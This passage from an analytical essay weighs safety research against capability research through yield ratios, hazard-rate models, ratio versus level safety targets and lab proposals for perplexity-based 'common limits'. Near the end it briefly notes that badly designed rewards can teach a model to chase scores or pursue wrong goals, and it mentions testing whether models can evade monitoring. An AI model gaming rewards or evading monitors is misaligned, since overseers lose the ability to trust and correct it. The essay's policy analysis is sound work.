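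*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI helped many more science graduates make such viruses and plan attacks, expected deaths from lone attackers would rise by 12,000 a year. By comparison, in a population of eight billion, the superforecasters' d is about 170,000 deaths a year, the experts' is about 3 million, and the break-even is more than 10 million. States and organized groups would add to the 12,000, but they would have to add an enormous number of deaths to change the conclusion about ordinary mortality.

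The danger may also start earlier than 2037. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points out that scientists have recently shown that AI can help produce new viruses, though that doesn't mean small groups can do it. An earlier start changes little in Clancy's model. With the experts' mortality estimates and the simpler health model, the return falls from 239 to 227 if the danger begins next year. If the danger has already begun, or if AI is only making published biology easier to use, pausing science wouldn't delay it, and the return is 305.

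A faster arrival of transformative AI would matter far more. Clancy assumes a 1.6% chance of it each year. Suppose the total chance of leaving present conditions is 10% a year instead of 2%. Because the benefits start after 74 years, almost none would arrive before present conditions ended, but much of the danger would. The break-even mortality in the simpler model drops from 0.15% to about 0.0004%, a fifth of the superforecasters' estimate, so faster science would not be worth its dangers in that model even without any risk of extinction. AI might also spread new medicines and technologies much faster, which would restore some of the benefit, but the model keeps the lag at 74 years.

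## Judging a single project by its yield ratio

Clancy's philanthropist could only speed up science as a whole. Most people who worry about research that produces both safety and danger face a smaller decision, such as whether to fund one project or publish one paper while everyone else carries on as before. Suppose a project adds a units to the protective stock S and c units to the hazard stock D. The project lowers risk if its yield ratio, a/c, is above the break-even ratio. People who use this test assume very different break-even ratios.

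The forum post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* says that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is both safety research and capability research, and that critics should object to its ratio of the two rather than argue, as people in AI often do, about which label fits. RLHF helps a lot with making products reliable enough to sell, and much less with stopping a superintelligence from killing everyone. The post adds that people who join AI companies to work on safety tend to look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for something they can just about defend to their acquaintances. Settling in this way is easy when the break-even ratio is vague.

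### The ratio that the remaining work requires

Gooen and Shovelain, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015), use the threshold form. Let F be the safety knowledge that the world still lacks before it can build a safe AGI, and G the capability it still lacks before it can build any AGI at all. The outcome is safe if the world completes F first. (FAI stands for "friendly AI", an older name for AI with values that humans would favour.) A project passes their test if

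a/c > F/G

In their example, F is 2,000 units and G is 200, so a project has to add more than ten units of safety for each unit of capability. Of three imaginary projects, a simulation of a rat fails, even though it produces six times as much safety as capability. A mathematics paper with a ratio of 11 and technical advocacy for friendly AI with a ratio of 14 both pass.

A project changes how much everyone else still has to do. If the rat simulation adds 6 units of safety and 1 of capability, the world needs 1,994 more units of safety before it produces another 199 of capability. That is 10.02 units of safety per unit of capability, slightly harder than the 10 needed before the project. After the mathematics paper, the world needs 1,989 units of safety for the same 199 units of capability, or 9.99 per unit.

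The condition is the same as a/F > c/G, so a project passes if it completes a larger fraction of the remaining safety work than of the remaining capability work. Units cause less trouble here than elsewhere because comparing fractions avoids having to decide how much safety equals how much capability. But it requires guessing how much of each kind of work is left, which may be no easier.

Passing is also a weak result. Gooen and Shovelain go on to imagine a safety venture that wants to guarantee a good outcome while the rest of the world adds E units of capability a year and almost no safety. The venture adds V units of safety a year and leaks l units of capability with each of them. Safety takes F/V years and capability takes G/(E + lV), so safety comes first if

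l < G/F − E/V

A venture that produces safety at 20 times the rate at which the world produces capability can leak up to 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 units of capability per unit of safety. At 12.5 times the world's rate, it can leak only 0.02. At ten times, it can leak nothing, and a slower venture fails even without leaks. Slower ventures have less room for leakage because the outside world produces more capability in the time they take to produce each unit of safety.

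The same inequality gives the speed that a venture would need if all its work had the ratio of one of the sample projects.

| Kind of work | Yield ratio | Leakage per unit of safety | Safety output needed, as a multiple of the world's capability output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat simulation | 6 | 0.17 | No amount is enough |
| Mathematics paper | 11 | 0.09 | 110 |
| Technical advocacy | 14 | 0.07 | 35 |
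| Work with no leakage | No limit | 0 | 10 |

Gooen and Shovelain made up the numbers in their example to show how the model works. They call the numbers "a bit depressing" but say F could turn out to be surprisingly small or G surprisingly large. The model assumes that both rates stay constant and that the venture's work doesn't influence anyone outside it.

### The ratio of everyone else's research

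Some safety researchers compare a project with the rest of the world's research instead. One imagines an AI field that is 3% safety and 97% capability. If equal effort adds equal amounts to each stock, the field's ratio is about 0.03, while a project that splits its effort evenly has a ratio of 1, more than thirty times higher. The researcher concludes that the typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about helping capability and a bit more about contributing enough to safety.

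If nobody knows what ratio of safety to danger the world needs, any project with a better ratio than the rest of the world helps, because it raises the world's ratio and any rise might be enough to meet the requirement. Suppose the required ratio could be anything from 0.01 to 100, with each tenfold range equally likely. A world with a ratio of 3/97 then has about a 12.3% chance of meeting the requirement. Adding an evenly split project equal to 1% of all existing research raises the world's ratio to 3.5/97.5 and its chance to 13.9%. A project of the same size that was only 2% safety would lower the chance slightly.

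But this evenly split project badly fails the test from the previous example, where the world needed ten units of safety for each unit of capability. One reader of the 3% argument objected that doing a little harm is not an achievement, even if the average researcher does a lot.

### Why the two tests disagree

Let R be the number of units of safety that the rest of the world will produce from now on for each unit of capability. Without the project, the world will have produced R·G units of safety by the time AGI arrives, and the outcome is safe if that is at least F. With the project, it will have produced

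a + R·(G − c)

The project can change the outcome only if R·G was already close to F, and it helps if a is greater than R·c, so the break-even ratio of a to c is R. But when R·G is close to F, R is nearly equal to F/G, so the two tests agree whenever the project could change the outcome. They disagree in practice because the people using them are sure of different things.

If someone is confident that R will stay at 0.03 but has no idea how hard safety is, the close races are the worlds where safety turns out to be easy and 0.03 is almost enough. An evenly split project helps in those worlds. If someone is instead confident that F/G is 10 but doesn't know what the rest of the world will do, the close races are the cases where it turns decisively to safety before AGI arrives. The project then uses up a unit of capability to gain one unit of safety, when other people would have gained ten.

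Anyone sure of both figures should think the project makes no difference. With F at 2,000 and G at 200, the world would have about 6 new units of safety when AGI arrived, or about 7 with the project.

Most people are sure of neither. For a small project, the break-even ratio is then the average of R across the close races, and the current ratio matters only as evidence about R in those races. If R is 0.03 in nine-tenths of them and 10 in the remaining tenth, the average is about 1.03, and the evenly split project falls just short of breaking even. So a modest chance that the world will succeed narrowly after a late change in priorities is enough to reverse the conclusion of the 3% argument.

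A more pessimistic view is that research at its present ratio has no chance of succeeding, and that the only hope is something outside research, such as a treaty. On that view, a small addition to safety is nearly worthless and time is what matters, so c is almost the only number worth considering. Whether the world as a whole should aim for a ratio at all is a separate question.

### A rule for danger that builds up over time

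Both tests treat the danger as a race that is decided once, when AGI arrives. If risk also builds up before then, bringing AGI forward shortens the time the world is exposed to the systems it already has.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI laboratory with both state risk and step risk, and lets safety knowledge scale down every later hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same approach. In the notation used here,

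hazard rate = [h(D) + k(D)·dD/dt] · e^(−S)

The term h(D) is the state risk of having systems at level D in the world, and k(D) is the step risk of each unit of new capability. This is the exponential form with ζ = 1, so speed doesn't change the step risk of a given advance.

We can derive a break-even ratio from this. Suppose everyone else adds s units to the protective stock and d units to the hazard stock each month, and the project delivers all its results today. Those results add c units to the hazard stock, so the world reaches every higher hazard level c/d months earlier than it would without the project.

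At each of those later levels, the world has a more units of safety knowledge from the project. It also has s·c/d fewer units from everyone else, who had less time to work. The net gain is a − s·c/d. Let X be the cumulative risk that still lies ahead. Since a small gain in S lowers all later risk by about the same fraction, this changes the total by

−(a − s·c/d) · X

The world also spends c/d fewer months at about its present level. If H is the current state hazard, h(D)·e^(−S), this removes a further H·c/d of risk. The step risk of the jump is the same whoever makes it, so it does not affect the comparison.

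Adding the two effects, the project lowers cumulative risk if

(a − s·c/d) · X + H·c/d > 0

and dividing by c·X gives

a/c > (s − H/X) / d

If a project brings everything forward by a month, the world loses a month of other people's safety research, which would have cut later risk by a fraction s. It also avoids a month of exposure at the present level of risk, which is a fraction H/X of all the risk still to come. The project's own safety knowledge has to offset any remaining increase in risk, s − H/X.

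When state risk is negligible, H/X is close to zero and the condition becomes a/c > s/d, which compares the project's ratio with everyone else's. When H/X is larger than s, the right-hand side is negative, and even a project that adds only capability lowers the risk. This is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for acceleration, but it holds only if the present month is dangerous enough to outweigh the safety research that would have happened in it.

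### The rule with numbers in it

The rule requires a value for s. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this kind of hazard function to AI agreements. There, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level by 0.36, which makes s about 0.086 a month. The next table shows how much safety knowledge a project would have to add for each month it brings AI progress forward.

| State risk of one month at the present level, as a share of all remaining risk | Safety knowledge needed per month brought forward | The same, as a share of everyone else's monthly safety output |
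|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.086 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.066 | 77% |
| 5% | 0.036 | 42% |
| 8.6% or more | None | 0% |

The applicable row can change quickly. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top experts in 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way, so X starts at about 1.39. The calibration in *Agreements Have a Clock* puts three-quarters of the hazard in the last three months. Together, these figures put about 0.35 of the 1.39 in the first 15 months, or 0.023 a month. Even if all of that were state risk, it would be less than 2% of the remaining risk per month. An early project would have to supply at least four-fifths of a month's safety research for every month it saved.

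The conclusion may reverse in the last three months. If the danger were spread evenly over that period, the first month would account for a third of the remaining risk. H/X would then exceed 0.086 if state risk made up more than about a quarter of the total hazard, and pure capability work would make the world safer. This result depends on the scenario's assumption that the danger ends when AI reaches the final level. If a powerful system remained dangerous for years afterwards, X would be larger, H/X would be smaller, and faster progress would be much less attractive.

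The value of s has not been measured either, since *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. When state risk is negligible, an error here matters little, because if all safety research is half as useful as people think, a and s both halve and the comparison stays the same. When state risk is significant, the error matters, because the less safety research achieves in general, the less the world loses by giving up a month of it, and the better any acceleration looks.

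### Estimating how much time a project costs

The rule doesn't need a unit for capability, because c enters only through c/d, the amount of time by which a project speeds up the arrival of later systems. People sometimes try to estimate that time.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a researcher who led some of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI defends that early work. They guess "wildly" that it and related language-model training sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. With s at 0.086 a month, three days come to about 0.009, so the work would have been worth it if it cut later risk by 1%.

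A commenter thought the estimate was far too low, arguing that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft worth something like $10 billion of investment in capability. The researcher replied that RLHF had made only a modest difference to quality. In the researcher's view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy for anyone to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were, which people would have discovered by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. If the true figure were three months instead of three days, the work would have had to cut later risk by about 23% to break even. Because the two disagreed this much about a launch that had already happened, estimating c for a future project will probably be hard.

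The researcher also argues that losing an early week matters little, since little work that reduced AI risk was going on in any given week of 2018. This depends on what drives safety research. If researchers learn mainly from the systems that exist at the time, then skipping a week in 2018 loses a week of safety research at the 2018 rate, when s was small. But if the safety field grows over time through hiring and training that don't depend on the state of AI, the lost week is one just before dangerous AI arrives, when the field is much larger. The defence assumes something close to the first case, on the grounds that most effective safety work will happen on systems much closer to being dangerous. Early acceleration looks considerably worse in the second case.

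Both a and c should count only what the project changes. If another group would have published the same method a few months later, the project brings both the safety benefit and the capability forward by a few months, and the lasting effect of either may be small. The RLHF defence also relies on this reasoning, because its author expected other people to develop the method as it became more useful commercially. But inventors can take less credit for the safety a method provides when other people were likely to develop it anyway.

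### When contributions don't add up

All of these rules add up research contributions as if they were interchangeable. A commenter on Gooen and Shovelain's post complained that this resembles a video game in which the player collects research points. The commenter argued that in reality AGI requires certain key insights, safe AGI requires others, and some insights are probably needed for both.

The model still works when safety and capability share insights, but the order of work then matters. Suppose that any AGI project would also need 150 of the 2,000 missing units of safety knowledge, so that learning each one adds a unit to both stocks. Today such work has a ratio of 1 against a requirement of 10, and fails. If researchers first complete the other 1,850 units without adding to capability, 150 units of safety and 200 of capability remain. The requirement has then fallen to 0.75, and the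 same work passes. Work that is harmful now may therefore become necessary later. In the comments on the post, one of its authors similarly advised starting with the easy work that needs no secrecy.

Lumpy progress is harder to deal with. If a dangerous method requires ten findings, the first nine may each look harmless, and the tenth then has a very large c. A researcher who judges each paper separately could publish nine-tenths of the method without failing the test. Uncertainty helps, because if nobody knows how many findings the method needs, each one has some chance of completing it, and people can assign it a share of the expected harm. This works only if they actually assign that share to the early findings, which in practice they are tempted to count as zero.

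A safety result can also be lumpy, in that half of a proof that a system is safe may be worth nothing. The exponential form assigns more value to partial results, but it suits independent safeguards better than a single unsolved problem.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

Another objection is that a ratio measures the amount of research but not the minimum time it takes. One safety researcher illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. 900 of them divide into five-year pieces that many people can do in parallel. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to solve them. A project that brings AGI forward by two years then leaves too little time, even if it completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

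The general rule can accommodate this only if a counts progress on whatever is holding safety back. In the toy model, the project's 900 person-years add nothing to a, because the divisible work would have been finished in time anyway, and the two lost years reduce the time available for the long problems. The researcher suspects that most claims of "two units of safety for one of capability" count divisible work that isn't holding safety back, since observing the behaviour of existing AI systems is easy to divide among many people and finding the right concepts is not.

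But capability research also has steps that must be done in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Similarly, parts of an AI training run have to wait for earlier parts, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work. At any moment, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research effort or the means of dividing it up.

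If slow steps already limit capability research, a safety project whose spillover helps only with easily divided capability work may not bring AGI forward at all, in which case c/d is close to zero. The worst project helps with safety work that had time to spare and shortens the longest sequence of steps in capability research. Tools for coordinating teams of AI agents, which Trammell gives as an example of technology that raises the limit, could help both safety and capability research, and it is unclear which they would help more.

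The 25-year figure is invented, and it matters a great deal. In an 18-month scenario like Gan's, nobody could finish a 25-year sequence, regardless of what anyone leaked or withheld, unless AI researchers could shorten it. The objection is strongest when the longest piece of safety work takes only slightly less time than the world has left.

### Secrecy

A project's c also depends on who learns its findings. Gooen and Shovelain count only the capability knowledge that reaches the group that eventually builds AGI, so safety organizations could share risky findings with each other as long as none leaked. If the rat simulation's team publishes all its safety results but only half of its capability results, the project's ratio rises from 6 to 12, which is enough to pass.

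Results are rarely so easy to divide. If readers need some of the withheld material to understand what is published, and the safety value of the published part falls by a third, the ratio is 4 to 0.5, or 8, and the project fails again. Secrecy also keeps the work from people who might have corrected it or joined the field because of it.

Most AI developers ignore theoretical papers until a working demonstration shows that the idea is useful, so a paper without one may have a small c even if its contents matter. But obscurity won't hide the paper from the rare pioneer who already knows what to look for and will search little-known literature to find it.

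How long a secret has to last depends on when safe AGI arrives. In the comments on Gooen and Shovelain's post, one of the authors guessed that a group that worked out how to build AGI could keep the method secret for twenty years at most, and said that the existence of such a secret would be very frightening. Twenty years of secrecy would be as useful as permanent secrecy if safe AGI arrived in ten years. If it took thirty, the secret would only postpone the harm, and the project's c should include all of it.

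## Aiming for a ratio or for a level of safety

A break-even ratio can help a funder decide about one project. A government or a large AI company affects the totals, so it also needs a target for the two stocks. A ratio target is a rule that keeps the protective stock at or above some multiple r of the hazard stock,

S ≥ r·D

or that makes S/D rise over time. A level target is a rule that aims for a stated amount of the protective stock, S*, usually before the hazard stock reaches some point D*. "Two units of safety for every unit of capability" is a ratio target. "No stronger models until we can tell when a model is lying" is a level target. Both sound sensible, but the world can meet either of them while the danger grows.

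### A map of the two stocks

The difference is easiest to see on a graph with danger (D) on the horizontal axis and safety (S) on the vertical axis. A point represents the state of the world, and research moves it up and to the right. The slope of its path is the yield ratio. Fast and slow research follow the same path because the graph has no time axis.

A ratio target is a ray from the origin with slope r, and the world meets the target while it is on or above the ray. A level target is a horizontal line at height S*. A deadline adds a vertical line at D*, and the world has to reach the horizontal line first.

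Neither target shows how dangerous a point is. For that one needs contours, like the height lines on a hiking map, each joining points with the same hazard rate. Under the power form, the contour for a hazard rate h is

S = (c/h)^(1/β) · D^(ε/β)

If ε = β, the contours are rays from the origin, like ratio targets. If ε > β, they curve upwards, and S has to grow by a larger percentage than D to keep the hazard rate constant. If β > ε, they get flatter as D grows but never become horizontal. In the exponential form, if h(D) grows like e^D, the contours are parallel lines with a slope of 1, so keeping the hazard rate constant requires a constant difference between S and D, not a constant ratio.

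The slope of the contour at the world's present position is the yield ratio at which research leaves the hazard rate unchanged. Under the power form it is (ε/β)·(S/D). In the example with the peak at K = 8, the slope equals the research's yield ratio of 1 exactly at that peak. (The rules for single projects differ from this because they also count the effect on later risk.)

Shovelain and Kristoffersson drew a similar diagram in 2020, but with distances on the axes instead of stocks. In their main example, the horizontal axis is the world's distance from an unfriendly AI and the vertical axis is its distance from a friendly one. The future is permanently settled once either distance falls below zero. In the notation used here, the distances are D* − D and S* − S, so their diagram is the threshold form with the origin moved to the point where D = D* and S = S*.

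Shovelain and Kristoffersson suggest that the picture can help people find out where they disagree. Two researchers may agree about how far a research programme would bend the path towards the friendly outcome, but disagree about whether it would bend in time because one of them thinks unfriendly AI is much closer. The picture can't settle which of them is right, and it has no fixed unit of distance. Shovelain and Kristoffersson mention work hours, bits of information, computing time, calendar time and probability, which could give very different maps.

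A commenter proposed a funding policy based on this picture. If the distances to friendly and unfriendly AI are 100 and 10, a government could apply Gooen and Shovelain's test and refuse to fund any project with a yield ratio below ten. It could also refuse any project with a 1% or higher chance of covering all ten units to unfriendly AI at once. The second condition is a good idea because a project with an excellent average ratio can still have a small chance of disaster. But it limits the risk from each project, not the total risk. If a hundred approved projects each have an independent 0.9% chance of covering all ten units at once, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of them will.

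A target level of safety implies a required ratio at every moment, but that ratio changes as conditions change, as in Gooen and Shovelain's example.

### The case for a ratio

Some dangers grow with capability, so protection has to grow too. A company that runs twice as many AI agents has roughly twice as much behaviour to check. Any fixed amount of checking would become inadequate as the company added agents, so a ratio of protection to capability seems the natural way to state the goal.

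A ratio target is also easy to divide among laboratories. If each laboratory adds at least r units of safety for each unit of capability, then all of them together do too, and none of them has to know what the others are doing. Under a level target, if the world needs 50 more units of safety knowledge, somebody has to decide who produces them, and each laboratory has a reason to leave the work to the others.

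Suppose the world holds S/D constant. If β = ε, the hazard rate is constant too, and the catastrophe eventually happens. At 0.5% a year, the cumulative hazard over 500 years is 2.5, which gives a 92% chance of catastrophe. Holding the ratio at its present value therefore stops the danger from getting worse, but that isn't enough if the danger is already too high.

Raising the ratio can solve this if it rises fast enough. With β = 1 and the same starting hazard rate, if the ratio improves by 1% a year, compounding, X approaches 0.5 and the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is 39%. If the ratio rises by the same absolute amount each year and doubles in the first century, the hazard rate falls like 1/t. The chance of catastrophe is then 59% after 500 years and 90% after 10,000 years, and catastrophe is certain eventually. Both policies raise the ratio, and they look much the same for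 decades.

When β and ε differ, the same ratio of S to D also produces different hazard rates at different scales. Suppose S is three times D, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, and both stocks grow a hundredfold. With ε = 1.5 and β = 1, the hazard rate rises to 1%. With ε = 1 and β = 1.5, it falls to 0.01%. Holding it at 0.1% in the first case would require S to grow a thousandfold, which would raise the ratio from 3 to 30. Anyone who proposes a ratio should therefore state the level of capability it applies to.

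One alignment researcher has the more basic objection that a better ratio of alignment to capability is not enough for survival. Suppose that avoiding catastrophe takes 50 units of safety knowledge, and that the world starts with S = 1 and D = 100 and some years later has S = 2 and D = 150. The ratio has improved by a third, but the world has only 4% of the safety knowledge it needs. If research continues to add one unit of safety for every 50 of capability, the remaining 48 units will come with another 2,400 units of capability. It seems unlikely that capability could grow that much before causing a catastrophe.

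The objection is right about ratios as goals, but it doesn't show that the new research was harmful, since that depends on what would have happened without the research. The researcher suspected that a better version of the ratio model existed but didn't know what it was.

It is also easy to bias an estimated ratio in one's own favour. In a comment on the forum post *a note about differential technological development*, a reader points out that most of the ways a piece of work could advance alignment haven't happened yet. A clever person can therefore argue for any net effect, and people want to conclude that the work they are already doing is good. The commenter who proposed the funding policy similarly advised people to discount their estimates for their own projects. The same temptation exists with levels, but a target like "detect 99% of planted flaws" leaves less room for guesswork than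 an estimate of everything that might follow from a paper.

### The case for a level

Some problems stay solved, and applying the solution costs little compared with the technology itself. For example, engineers send messages over noisy lines using error-correcting codes, which add a little redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors. Builders use materials that don't burn, even in buildings far larger than anyone originally had in mind.

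For a problem like this, a ratio target wastes effort. Suppose 50 units of safety knowledge are enough at any level of capability. If the world already has those 50 units and D grows from 100 to 1,000, S/D falls from 0.5 to 0.05, even though the world is no more dangerous. Holding the ratio at 0.5 would require another 450 units of safety knowledge that nobody needs.

But a level target can fail badly if the problem doesn't stay solved. Suppose S and D are both 10, and the target is S = 20. Researchers reach it, but by then D has grown to 40. With β = ε = 1, the hazard rate has doubled. Reaching the target would have lowered the hazard rate only if D had stayed below 20.

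The result depends on the form of the hazard rate. If the hazard rate were proportional to D·e^(−S), the same changes in the stocks would cut it by more than 99.9%. Someone who believes in strong, independent safeguards therefore need not worry much about how D changes after the target is met. Under the power form, no level of S is safe for every D, so the target also needs a limit on D.

A level target also requires someone to judge whether the world has reached the level. One researcher imagines an alignment method that solves a large part of the problem and adds nothing to capability, so its yield ratio is infinite. If well-funded organizations wrongly take it for a full solution, they may build something they would otherwise have been afraid to build. Publishing the method could then do harm if the rest of the problem takes longer to solve, or if it takes too long to persuade the organizations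 that they are wrong. A ratio target doesn't prevent this mistake, but a level target makes it more likely, because it lets people continue once they believe they have reached the level.

### Problems that stay solved and problems that don't

A writer on AI risk has proposed describing both kinds of problem with one function, which gives the safety investment required at each level of investment in capability. The safety tax is the required safety investment divided by the capability investment. If a technology needs $10 of safety spending for each $100 of capability spending, the tax is 10%. For a problem with a lasting solution, the required investment levels off, so the tax falls towards zero as capability investment grows. For a continuing problem such as computer security, where new infrastructure gives attackers new ways in, the required investment keeps rising.

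Many problems have features of both. The following numbers are invented, and show the total safety investment required, with the tax in brackets.

| Kind of problem | At 100 of capability | At 1,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved once | 50 (50%) | 50 (5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Continuing | 10 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Mostly solved, with upkeep | 52 (52%) | 70 (7%) | 250 (2.5%) |
| Hardest in the middle | 5 (5%) | 400 (40%) | 600 (6%) |

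A constant ratio is safe throughout only if it is at least as high as the highest tax in the row. A fixed level stays safe only if it is at least as high as the largest amount the technology will ever require, and a continuing problem has no such maximum. A fixed level suits the problem in the top row, where 50 units are always enough. A constant ratio of 50% would also work there, but it would use 5,000 units by the end. The continuing problem needs a ratio of exactly 10%. The problem with upkeep needs a level of 50 units first, and then a ratio of 2% on top of it.

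In the bottom row, a world used to a tax of 5% or 10% will fall far short when the required tax jumps to 40%. Its past safety would not help, and might make it harder to persuade anyone to accept the higher tax. The same writer guesses that AI follows this pattern, with the highest tax probably needed while AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent.

The analysis so far treats "safe" as yes-or-no, which the writer admits is a simplification. If there are several levels of acceptable risk, each has its own curve. When people understand a problem well, and more safety just means more backups, the curves are probably close together, so a little extra investment greatly reduces the risk. When nobody knows how hard the problem is, the curves are far apart. For AI, one person's estimate of the required investment could easily be a hundred times another's.

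Measuring both quantities by spending gives them a common unit, but it works poorly under joint production. An accountant has to count a dollar spent on interpretability under one heading, count it under both, or invent a way to split it. A company could report paying a 30% safety tax while much of that money was making its next model stronger.

### A limit on the hazard itself

Both targets are meant to keep the hazard rate low. A ratio target corresponds exactly to a fixed hazard rate when β = ε, because its ray is then a contour of the hazard rate. A level target does so when further growth in D adds no more danger. Otherwise, each target is a straight-line approximation to a curved contour.

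A straight line can approximate the contour well over a short distance. Suppose ε = 1.5 and β = 1, with D at 100, S at 300 and a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. A policy could keep the ratio of S to D at 3, keep S at its present level, or follow the contour.

| Policy | S when D = 120 | Hazard rate | S when D = 1,000 | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio | 360 | 0.11% | 3,000 | 0.32% |
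| Constant level | 300 | 0.13% | 300 | 3.2% |
| Constant hazard rate | 394 | 0.10% | 9,487 | 0.10% |

The choice between a constant ratio and a constant level of safety hardly matters for the next 20% of growth in capability. After a tenfold increase, keeping the level constant is thirty times as dangerous as intended, and keeping the ratio constant is three times as dangerous. Either target can serve as a rule of thumb if people revise it often. The faster D grows, the more often they need to revise it, and in AI D grows very quickly.

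Even a constant hazard rate isn't enough in the long run, for the same reason that a constant ratio wasn't. The limit on the hazard rate has to fall over time. If it starts at 0.14% a year and halves every fifty years, X never exceeds about 0.1, and the chance that the catastrophe never happens is about 90%.

This affects how to read public statements about acceptable risk. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that the risks of AI can never be exactly zero but that the right choices can make them very small. A one-time risk of 1% is fairly small, but a 1% risk repeated every year compounds to 63% over a century.

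Nobody can measure the hazard rate of a catastrophe that has never happened, so policy cannot limit it directly. A practical alternative is to combine several level targets with several capability limits. Developers may not go past D₁ until safety reaches S₁, or past D₂ until it reaches S₂. On the graph, these rules form a staircase that stays close to a contour if the steps are well chosen.

Safety that is adequate at one limit may become inadequate before developers reach the next. With the numbers above, suppose the limits are at D = 100 and D = 200. Developers might require only the 300 units of safety that are adequate at 100. But once they pass the first limit they can go up to 200, where the hazard rate would be 0.28% instead of 0.1%. To keep it at 0.1% throughout, they need 849 units before they pass the first limit. Smaller steps reduce the problem. If the next limit were at 110,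 the hazard rate with 300 units would rise no higher than about 0.115%.

### What AI developers say they are aiming for

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that safety and capability often have to advance together, and that it was important for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase. That ratio is the slope of the path, whereas a ratio target concerns S/D, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose both stocks start at 100. In the first year D gains 100 and S gains 10, and in the second D gains 100 and S gains 20. The ratio of progress doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, while S/D falls from 1 to 0.55 and then to 0.43.

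Anthropic's strategy is to demonstrate that responsible practices are possible, so that the rest of the industry copies them. thezvi objects that the best practices on offer are still woefully inadequate, and that Anthropic speeds up the race while spreading them. This is again the complaint that safety can improve but remain far below the required level.

By autumn 2026, OpenAI was talking more about levels of safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Jakub Pachocki wrote in September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards.

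In November, Pachocki (2026) suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* a shared measure of capability on which to base such standards. He also proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof that safeguards are adequate before developers pass each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

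This proposal sets level targets in steps, although measuring AI against people adds something like a ratio. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't state where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to developers who broke the rules. Without those details, nobody can tell how much risk the targets allow.

To place a limit on D, developers need a way to measure it. Pachocki suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. A lower figure means the model predicts better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He says it was not obvious in advance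 which abilities would appear at which scores. This makes it hard to set D* early enough, because people may not learn which abilities come with a score until they build a model that reaches it.

A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power. A researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, pointed out that much of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. A company could therefore build ever stronger models while staying under a computing limit. Perplexity would still reflect the improvement, because a better predictor has lower perplexity however little computing power the company used to train it.

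But the measure covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal, Kaplan (2026) stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. His comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, shows how much this matters. The capability index in the table is one Anthropic uses internally.

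| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) similarly reports that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

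Comparisons between companies are harder still. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. If one company's models split the same text into 20% more tokens, a loss of 0.90 per token becomes 0.75, although the model predicts the text equally well. A limit would have to use loss per word or per character, measured on the same text for every company. Pachocki said that limits should rest on perplexity "and other measurements", so these problems don't rule out the proposal, but most of the work may have to go into the other measurements.

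Kaplan would combine capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor.

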